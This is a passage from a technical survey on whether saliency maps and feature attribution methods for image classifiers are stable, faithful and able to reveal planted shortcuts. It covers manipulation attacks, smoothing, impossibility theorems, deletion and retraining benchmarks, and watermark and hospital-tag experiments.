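Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the large number of pixels makes maps even easier to change. Suppose a neuron has 150,528 weights of equal size, one for each number in a photograph, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. Changing every number by 0.01 with random signs typically changes the neuron's input by about 0.01. If the signs match those of the weights, the input changes by 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9, which can move the neuron well past a bend. Such a change would also alter the output of a network with a single neuron, but in larger networks the direction that most affects the map need not be the one that most affects the prediction.

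Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than the map, because the gradient correctly measures sensitivity to tiny changes at both images. Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness* that a network may have several redundant routes to the same answer, so a small disturbance can make it switch routes without changing its output. On this view, a change in the map may reflect a real change in how the network processes the image.

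That defends the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, but how much a function uses an input depends on its response to realistic changes, which are usually larger. From (1.01, 1), raising either input by 1 raises S by about 1. If changes of that size are the realistic ones, the function uses both inputs about equally, and a map of (1, 0) is misleading even though it is the correct gradient. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) ask for a map that stays the same under small changes that don't affect the decision, but changes when a small change flips the decision. The gradient map in the example fails the first requirement.

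### Smoothing and its price

Dombrowski and colleagues' remedy is to round off the corners. When computing the map, they replace each ReLU with the softplus function,

softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βz))

which is nearly a ReLU for large β and much smoother for small β. The maximum curvature in their theorem is at most proportional to β. With β = 1 in the two-input example, the gradient is about (0.5025, 0.4975) at the first point and (0.4975, 0.5025) at the second, so the map barely moves, and it gives both inputs nearly equal credit.

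On manipulated photographs, lowering β to around 1 recovered the original maps. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but this was substantially harder. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a single neuron, this smoothing is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular type of noise. In deep networks, the two methods gave similar-looking maps and similar protection against manipulation, but SmoothGrad has to run the network once for every noisy copy of the image.

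An obvious weakness of the smoothed map is that it describes a smoothed network, not the one that made the prediction. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, show how much the two networks can differ. They trained ResNet-50 on a small subset of ImageNet, then looked for the tiny disturbance that most changed the direction of the gradient map. On their scale, 0 means no change and 2 means a complete reversal.

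| Remedy | Accuracy | Change in the map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 |
| Smooth activations, substituted after training | 10% | 0.00 |
| Smooth activations throughout training | 75% | 0.10 |
| Training on adversarially altered images | 78% | 0.21 |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

Replacing the activation functions with smooth ones after training made the map perfectly stable but reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Dombrowski and colleagues keep the original network for predictions, so their users would not see this drop. But if the smoothed network can no longer recognise anything, its map is poor evidence about the original network. Accuracy fell much less in a vision transformer, from 67% to 59%.

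The other remedies apply during training. The learning rate sets how far each training step adjusts the weights, and Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that large steps steer the network away from solutions with high curvature. Raising the learning rate is attractive because it adds almost no training time, whereas the gradient penalty made training take about four times as long. But it did not reliably help attention maps. Attention weights must add up to 1, and higher learning rates let the network concentrate them on fewer patches, where a disturbance can change them more. Mehrpanah and colleagues also computed all their gradients from log-probabilities instead of logits, so the softmax objection does not apply to their results.

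Training on adversarially altered images also makes the maps cleaner. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows mathematically that such training acts like a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values, a type of penalty that pushes many values to zero. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing of the feature maps. The cleaner map is a true gradient, but of a differently trained network, so none of these remedies helps someone who has to explain an existing network.

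Nor does stability bring fidelity with it. In a follow-up study, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on small photographs with smooth activations, a penalty on curvature and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. They then added random noise equal to 2.5% of the pixel range and correlated the maps from before and after:

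| Method | Ordinary network | Smoother network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Smoother training helped every method. But the two most stable methods, guided backpropagation and this version of LRP, also largely ignore the network's later layers, which probably contributes to their stability. A method that produced the same map for every image would be more stable than any of them. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) notes more generally that a very stable map can still highlight a misleading region.

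## Whether a map predicts what changing the input would do

Inferring something about a network from a bright patch on a saliency map depends mostly on the third premise, that changing the high-scoring inputs would change the output. Some researchers have studied this premise by proving what a score can and can't predict. Others change the highlighted pixels and measure the effect on the output.

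### The impossibility theorem

Suppose a lender's network has one input x, an applicant's income, and outputs a credit score. Compare two versions of it:

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = 4x − 6 ReLU(x − 0.5)

One network computes f₁(x) = x from an applicant's income x. Another computes f₂(x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. For an applicant at x = 1 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients averages the slope from 0 to 1. The slope of f₁ is always 1, and the slope of f₂ is 4 up to the halfway point and −2 after it, which also averages 1. Income therefore gets a score of 1 in both networks, but raising it to 1.1 raises f₁ to 1.1 and lowers f₂ to 0.8.

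Two networks can also behave identically near the applicant and get opposite scores. The function

f₃(x) = 2 − 3x + 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

equals x from 0.5 upwards, just like f₁. But it starts at 2, so its score is 1 − 2 = −1.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that every complete and linear method has this problem. They call a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of one input each, the method gives each input the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

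The theorem concerns a user who sees one feature's score and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near x, such as "rising" and "falling". Let p be the user's chance of being right about a rising model, in the worst case over all such models, and q the same for falling models. Then

p + q ≤ 1

Flipping a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the score guarantees no improvement on guessing.

Besides completeness and linearity, the proof needs two assumptions. The baseline must reach outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with a few linear pieces elsewhere, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can do.

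The proof uses models that depend on only one feature. For such a model, linearity and completeness imply that the feature's score equals f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. We can give the function any behaviour near x, choose its value at x′ to produce any score, and join the two parts with straight lines. The score therefore gives no information about the function's behaviour near x.

This is a worst-case result. Any single number will be the same for many different functions, and the ones that cause trouble may be rare. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues also considered simple curves such as ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a lies between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues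 also give a more general result of this kind, with error rates between 25% and 50%.

### Which methods escape, and what they can tell

The plain gradient is not complete, and it distinguishes f₁ from f₂. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects whether a model responds to a feature if the change is small enough. The theorem also does not cover SmoothGrad and LIME, because they describe the model near x. It does not cover any method if the model is known to be linear.

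The theorem does not cover occlusion, which is not complete in general, as the example of two inputs that saturate together showed. But for a model with one feature, occlusion with a fill-in value of 0 gives f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both f₁ and f₂. This value correctly predicts the effect of setting the feature to 0, but it can't be used to predict the effect of a small increase.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that a complete method, meaning one whose scores account for the whole output, can't also give zero to every feature that has no effect near the input. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat around x = 2, so the gradient scores x at 0 there, while integrated gradients scores it at 1.

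Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether ordinary training avoids the problem. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets: five tables, such as credit applications, and three collections of small images. For 20 test examples per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then tested whether a feature's score predicted which direction raised the output, and whether it identified the features that the output was unusually responsive to.

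SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to random. The image features were single pixels, though, and changing one pixel slightly may have almost no effect on a classifier. People read maps by region, and although the theorem extends to groups of features, the experiment doesn't show how well a map predicts the effect of changing a dog's whole face.

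Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to state the question precisely and then run the network on altered inputs. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, or whether it has no effect at all. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of input, an effect of size ε must be visible over a stretch of inputs, so random queries will eventually land on it. The chance that n queries find the effect is

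1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and a feature with no effect never causes a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, and five queries succeed 92% of the time. For ten pixels that may change together, such as those of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach works only for someone who already has a particular region and a particular change in mind.

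### Inputs that act together

Adding up scores for single features can give wrong predictions even for very simple functions. For x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1), setting either input to 0 lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to 0. To predict all three changes by addition, each input's score would have to be 1, but the two scores would also have to add up to 1, which is impossible. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a theorem of this type for functions with just one group of correlated features, and contrasts it with the work of Bilodeau and colleagues, who rely on more complex functions. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the example, a single score of 1 for the pair correctly predicts the effect of removing both.

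*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features nearly duplicate each other, as neighbouring pixels often do, no ranking of them can be both faithful and stable unless it allows ties. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different copies, so a ranking that is faithful to each network has to change between them, and is therefore not stable. The paper recommends averaging over many networks, which leaves the duplicates in a group unranked relative to each other.

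That remedy is sensible for someone who wants to learn about the data, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what one particular network uses. For that purpose, maps don't need to be stable across networks, because networks that use different pixels should have different maps.

### Deletion and insertion

The most common experimental test removes pixels in order of the map's scores. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave the test its usual form in *RISE*. In the deletion test, a program sets the highest-scoring pixels to a constant value, a few at a time, and records the probability of the predicted class at each step until none of the image is left. It plots that probability against the fraction of pixels removed and reports the area under the curve. A small area means the probability fell quickly, which counts in the map's favour. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy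 and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced these tests along with their own saliency method, RISE. It shows the network several thousand copies of the image, each with a random half or so of it dimmed, and scores a pixel by the average class probability over the copies in which that pixel is visible. On ImageNet photographs and the classifier ResNet-50, they obtained these areas:

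| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |

Such numbers are hard to judge without knowing what a random map would score. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports that score for insertion, using four networks and 2,000 ImageNet images. RISE scored far above the random map on all four networks (0.546 against 0.233 on one of them). Gradient times input and occlusion each scored below random on three of the four.

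These tests are attractive because they measure the network's response and don't rely on human opinion about where the object is. But they use only the order of the scores, so a map that gives three regions scores of 3, 2 and 1 gets the same result as one that gives them 100, 2 and 1. Each test also follows a single sequence of removals, so it gives little information about the effect of removing the third region alone.

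The bigger problem is that half-deleted photographs are unlike anything in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if the restored region is oval and the canvas is plain, the classifier may answer "balloon". They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, but they do not use blurring for deletion because classifiers are good at filling in small blurred patches from their surroundings. *SVD-Fusion CAM*, which reports both tests, also says they are imperfect because they use inputs the network has never seen. What a network uses depends on how it responds to realistic changes, and these tests make unrealistic ones, such as a grey hole in a dog's face.

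### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the average colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because they were unlike the images it was trained on.

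Their test, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), therefore retrains every time. The researchers compute a map for each training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, train a network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test set. They repeat the training five times. If the map found the informative pixels, accuracy should drop sharply. Two controls, a random ranking and a Sobel filter (a standard edge detector), make no use of the network at all. With 90% of pixels removed, the accuracies in percent were:

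| Ranking used to remove pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap (bird species) |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 |

Removing pixels at random lowered accuracy more than removing those that the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest. SmoothGrad did no better. On Birdsnap, a network trained without the top 90% of SmoothGrad's pixels still reached 65.02% accuracy, almost as high as one trained on whole photographs. The variants in the last two rows, which square the noisy gradients before averaging them or take their variance, beat the random ranking by a wide margin.

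Much of this result, which people often cite as proof that the standard maps are worse than random, depends on how Hooker and colleagues treated negative scores. They ranked pixels by signed score, so a pixel with a large negative score counted as the least important and stayed in the picture. When they squared each score before ranking, the same three methods did slightly better than random. Squaring gives the same order as taking absolute values, which is how Simonyan and colleagues originally defined the gradient map. A fairer summary would be that the standard maps are barely better than random, which is still a poor result.

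### What retraining measures

ROAR tests whether the removed pixels carried information that a new network can't find elsewhere, which is different from testing whether the original network used them. Suppose two pixels are always identical and the original network uses only one. A perfect map assigns all the importance to that pixel. If it is removed, a retrained network uses the copy instead, so accuracy stays the same and ROAR gives the map a poor score. Hooker and colleagues accept that redundancy can make a good map score poorly. They test several levels of removal, hoping that accuracy will drop once the last copy is gone.

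Their demonstration of why retraining is necessary has the opposite difficulty. They generated data with 16 inputs, all containing shared noise, of which only four carry information about the label. They ranked the 12 uninformative inputs as most important. Deleting inputs in that order quickly reduced the original linear model's accuracy. They regard this as a failure of the deletion test, because it gives a good score to the worst possible ranking. With retraining, accuracy held until they began deleting the informative inputs.

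But the uninformative inputs let the model cancel the shared noise, as the second measurement did in the two-input example of Kindermans and colleagues. If the model had learned to depend on them, the deletion test reacted correctly. The ranking is the worst possible one for finding information about the label, but not necessarily for finding what the model uses. ROAR therefore seems better suited to locating the signal than to showing what the network depends on.

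### Holes that give the answer away

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies another problem with retraining. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map marks the object, and ROAR removes it, leaving a hole in the same place. The retrained network can read the answer from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the correct map a low score.

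To test whether masks alone can reveal the class of real photographs, researchers trained a network on black-and-white masks that show which pixels a saliency map selected but not what those pixels contained. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A network can easily recover the mask from an image whose missing pixels all have the same colour.

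Leakage can't explain all of the ROAR results. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, which should leave outlines that reveal the class, but accuracy still fell sharply.

Rong and colleagues address this by filling in the missing pixels less conspicuously. They replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four neighbours that share a side with the pixel each have weight 1/6, and the four at the corners each have weight 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, a program solves for all the missing values together.

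The new filling made the test much more consistent. A consistent test should rank methods the same way whether it removes the most or the least important pixels first. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the two removal orders was −0.01 with a fixed colour and retraining, or no agreement, and 0.61 with the new filling. For instance, integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad had been the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other, but with the new filling it was the best in both.

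Retraining also no longer made much difference. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the resulting method ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with over an hour for ROAR. Because ROAD does not retrain the network, it also avoids the objection that ROAR tests a different one.

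Filling from neighbours has its own weakness. If someone removes a patch from the middle of a dog's plain black coat, the method fills it with black again. The image hardly changes, so the patch scores as unimportant even if the network responds strongly to black fur.

### Scores that depend on the test

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps. Blurring a map adds no information about the network, yet it often improves the score, so a better score may come from processing the map rather than from a better account of the network. This doesn't quite prove that the tests are wrong, because averaging a noisy estimate can make it more accurate without any new information, which was the idea behind SmoothGrad.

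Patch size also affects deletion and insertion scores. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper maps do better at deletion, and maps computed on a coarser grid do better at insertion because a spread-out map also restores secondary evidence. The paper suggests that this is why RISE does so well at insertion while the paper's own method leads at deletion. It favors deletion because the early steps, which influence the score most, use images close to the real photograph, whereas the early steps of insertion use images that are almost empty.

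Different papers' scores are hard to compare because there are so many choices to make in computing them. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found little consistency in how researchers compute these scores. They used reliability measures from psychological testing, which check whether different questions about the same trait give similar answers, and concluded that rankings of saliency methods can be untrustworthy. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude from a series of experiments that existing evaluations do not compare maps fairly or meaningfully, because each makes its own assumptions. They also found that the maps carry too little information to explain a network's accuracy, the relationship between classes, or the effect of modifying an image.

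A study of breast MRI scans gives a clear picture of how much the fill-in value can matter. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* used a vision transformer that sorts scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, with an accuracy of 57%. The researchers deleted patches in four ways. Three of them painted the patch black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from attending to the patch, so that it drops out of the computation and nothing takes its place. The areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better, were:

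| Map | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method is within 0.01 of random, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. With attention masking, the same maps are far better than random. The "black" value lay well outside the range of real scans, and the random map's low score suggests that black patches disrupted the network wherever they were placed. Hooker and colleagues found the same effect with random pixels. Someone who had tried only black patches could have concluded that none of these maps was useful.

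*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recommends attention masking for transformers, with the good argument that it introduces no false content. The input is still unusual for the network, which normally learns from complete images. Even with this protocol, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied on the full curve, while Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead over the first 30% of deletions (0.110 against 0.117). Most of the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion in a malignant scan, so the differences in the table were not visible in the maps themselves.

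### Searching for the regions that drive the output

A method can test directly how removing regions changes the output, without using gradients. Search-based methods cut the image into regions, often 64, and look for the ones that matter by running the network on partly masked copies. The standard greedy search starts with every region hidden. It tries revealing each one in turn, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats with the rest. Revealing all 64 regions this way takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 trials.

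In *PhaseWin*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce this to a number proportional to the number of regions. Their program scans all the remaining regions only occasionally, discards the unpromising ones, and compares the best candidates within a small window. They report nearly the same faithfulness as greedy search on classification, object detection and captioning.

They also corrected the usual justification for greedy search. Many of these methods want a set of regions X that is sufficient to produce the output and also necessary for it. With G(X) for the network's score when only X is visible, and U for all the regions, they maximise

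F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U without X)

Greedy search has a well-known guarantee if F has diminishing returns, meaning that a region never adds more when more regions are already visible. But under this formula, a region adds as much when it comes last as when it comes first, because both gains expand to the same four terms. If gains can never increase, and the first and last are equal, every gain in between must be equal too. The guarantee therefore holds only when regions don't interact, which excludes the cases of interest.

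Greedy search can miss the best set of regions when regions interact. Say region a alone gives a probability of 0.4, b or c alone gives 0.1, a with either gives 0.5, and b and c together give 0.9. Greedy search takes a first, so it ends up with a pair that gives 0.5 and misses the pair that gives 0.9. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by searching for a whole set of fixed size. Its program, TRACE, samples many sets, keeps the best, and then samples more often from the regions those sets share.

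Models that answer questions about pictures sometimes report objects that aren't there. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, a single intervention based on TRACE's set of regions corrected 94.44% of the errors made by Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96.00% of those made by LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

Searching for a mask is much closer to Bilodeau and colleagues' advice than computing a gradient map, because the question is explicit and the program answers it by querying the model. But these methods' good scores on insertion and deletion are weaker evidence than they seem, because the search optimises almost the same quantity that the tests measure. If the model responds oddly to masked images, a search over thousands of them will tend to find the oddest responses. When only two answers are possible, a mask might also flip the answer for reasons that have little to do with the picture's content. A convincing check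 would alter the chosen regions in a different and more realistic way, for example by painting in another plausible object, and see whether the prediction still holds.

### Whether the methods were asked the wrong question

Sarpong and Commey defend attribution methods in general. They argue that each method fixes certain choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare with, which path to follow, which altered inputs to sample, and which quantity to preserve on the way back through the network. They attribute many failures to users who don't know about these choices and expect an answer to a different question. When two methods disagree, they consider it "usually ill-posed" to ask which is correct. They want authors to report the choices along with the map, and they provide a ten-item checklist.

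The defence works well for f₁ and f₂. Integrated gradients correctly shows that both outputs are 1 higher than at the baseline, and nobody claimed that this difference would reveal the slope. The defence also explains much of the trouble with baselines and fill-in values, since black patches and attention masking reflect different ideas of what it means for part of the input to be absent.

A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change to the input, and occlusion predicts the effect of one particular replacement. Guided backpropagation also follows a definite rule, but no one has identified a change to the input whose effect its scores predict. A checklist is less useful for methods like this, because a user who knows the rule still would not know what the map means.

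When inputs interact, integrated gradients can fail to predict the effect of either removing an input or changing it slightly. For x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), it gives each input ½. But setting either input to 0 lowers the output by 1, and raising either by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. Even a user who knew every choice used to compute the ½ would have to run the network, or do the multiplication, to find these effects.

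## Whether maps reveal planted shortcuts, and to whom

In removal tests, researchers judge a map without knowing which features the network uses. They can avoid this problem by building a network whose features they know, then checking whether the map highlights them. They usually plant a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray.

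Relying on a shortcut is also known as the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he couldn't see them. People often make saliency maps to detect similar shortcuts in networks.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

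The strongest guarantee about what a network uses comes from its wiring. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet in which the last convolutional layer produces 14 by 14 feature maps, with all weights from the bottom nine rows to the next layer fixed at zero. Cells in the top five rows still respond to pixels some way below them, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the network's output at all. Its top five predictions included the correct label for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% without this change.

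They then made pictures containing two objects of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the blind part. For Grad-CAM and seven related methods, they took the square root of the sum of squared scores in the blind part and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. This ratio would be 0% for a correct map and about 49% for a map with the same value everywhere.

| Method | Pairs of ImageNet photographs | Generated pictures |
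|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Grad-CAM makes this mistake because it weights every cell of a feature map by the same average derivative. Suppose a feature map has two cells, one in the visible part with value 2 and derivative 1, and one in the blind part with value 3 and derivative 0. The average derivative is ½, so the map is (1, 1.5), and the cell that can't affect the output is brighter. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own derivative, which gives (2, 0).

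Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation tests, so its maps depend on the learned weights, yet they still highlight pixels the network can't use. They do favour the visible part, since Grad-CAM's score is well below that of a uniform map. HiResCAM's perfect result doesn't make it the best method overall, because it did worse than Grad-CAM on the breast MRI scans.

### Labels that only the planted feature predicts

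Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, proved that a network uses a region by removing every other clue to the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then altered only the images labeled positive, by adding a watermark or noise, blurring them, or changing their brightness or hue. A network that ignored the alteration would be right no more than half the time on average, so one that is right 95% of the time must be relying on it.

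Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, they measured the share of each map's total absolute score that fell within the region the alteration could affect. The share should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods tested reached that consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions covering 40% of the image.

This measure understates how clearly a region stands out when the rest of the map has low but nonzero scores. If a watermark covers 5% of the image and each of its pixels scores 20 times as high as any other pixel, anyone would notice it, yet it receives only 51% of the total. SHAP's average result was much less clear, with 69% of the total in 40% of the image, which means that pixels inside the region scored only about 3.3 times as high as those outside.

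The trends are more worrying than the averages. As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must be relying more on the alteration, but only SHAP's maps for watermarks clearly reflected this. SHAP also did better when the watermark was more visible, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, people need the most help with shortcuts that are hard to see.

Attention weights in a text classifier did even worse. In one set of beer reviews, the label depended only on whether every article had been changed to "a" or to "the". The network reached over 97% accuracy, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received just 8.6% of the attention.

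The maps generally highlighted a watermark's location better when the watermark was present than when it was missing. A network can label an image negative because there is no watermark, and a correct map might highlight the empty spot where one would have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept scores as correct anywhere the planted feature could have appeared, and criticise earlier tests for not doing so.

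### When the evidence could have been elsewhere

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested gradient maps on a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square pattern that carries no information about the label. The digit is on top in half the images. The networks labelled 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. But the gradient maps highlighted the pattern as well as the digit.

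Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map for one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images. They tested this explanation on a version of the dataset in which the digit was always on top, and the gradient maps highlighted only the digit. On the original dataset, integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also showed leakage, and LRP sometimes highlighted only the pattern. Gradient maps of adversarially trained networks didn't show leakage.

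A function of two inputs shows how leakage can happen. In each example, one input is 0 and the other is +1 or −1, which is also the label. The function x₁ + x₂ gets every label right. At (1, 0) its gradient is (1, 1), so the empty position scores as high as the one with the evidence. Shah and colleagues proved that training a very wide network with one hidden layer can lead to this kind of gradient, even though such a network could have a gradient that picks out the right position. Multiplying the gradient by the input would fix this example, because the empty position is 0, but the pattern in BlockMNIST isn't made of zeros.

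Whether leakage is an error depends on what the map is supposed to show. The network has to check both places, since the digit could be in either, and replacing the pattern with a second digit might well change the output. Highlighting the pattern therefore seems acceptable under Zhou and colleagues' rule. But it will mislead someone who takes the map to show the evidence in this image.

The problem may extend to ordinary photographs. Shah and colleagues kept fewer than 40% of the pixels in images from CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, then trained new networks on what remained. The networks did better with the pixels that had the smallest gradients than with those that had the largest.

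### Known and unknown shortcuts

Early results with planted backgrounds looked encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in their training set against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network told the two backgrounds apart with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the shortcut. Maps from 15 methods had similarity scores (SSIM) between 0.78 and 0.98 when compared with a reference map that highlighted the background.

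There are two reasons to discount these scores. The reference map was partly based on each method's own map of the background alone, so each method was partly compared with itself. When the reference was a plain mask of the background, a stricter test, VarGrad's score fell from 0.98 to 0.075, while most other methods scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Zhou and colleagues also found that a network trained on this dataset can do well with the animals alone. If the network uses both animal and background, a map that highlights only the background is wrong.

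Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a better check on what the network had learned. They added a hospital tag to the training hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, one of several age groups. They then added the tag to X-rays that the network had assigned to other age groups and counted how often the answer changed to "pre-puberty". They classed a network as relying on the tag if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time. They did the same with a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

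The table gives the SSIM between the maps for tagged images and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A good method should score high when the network uses the tag and low when it doesn't.

| Method | Hands, tag used | Hands, tag ignored | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
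| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlight the tag when the network uses it, but they also tend to when the network ignores it. For the dogs, the gradient map was slightly closer to the tag-only map when the network ignored the tag than when it used it. Clark and colleagues found much the same with their watermarks on cats and dogs. A bright tag on a map is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

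A person who doesn't suspect the tag may also happen to inspect images that don't contain one. For untagged hand X-rays, the maps of the two kinds of network had an SSIM of 0.35 to 0.39 with the three gradient-based methods and 0.75 with guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues regard scores below 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. But someone with only one network has no other maps to compare, and no tag in the image to draw their attention. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it, even in images that had the blur.

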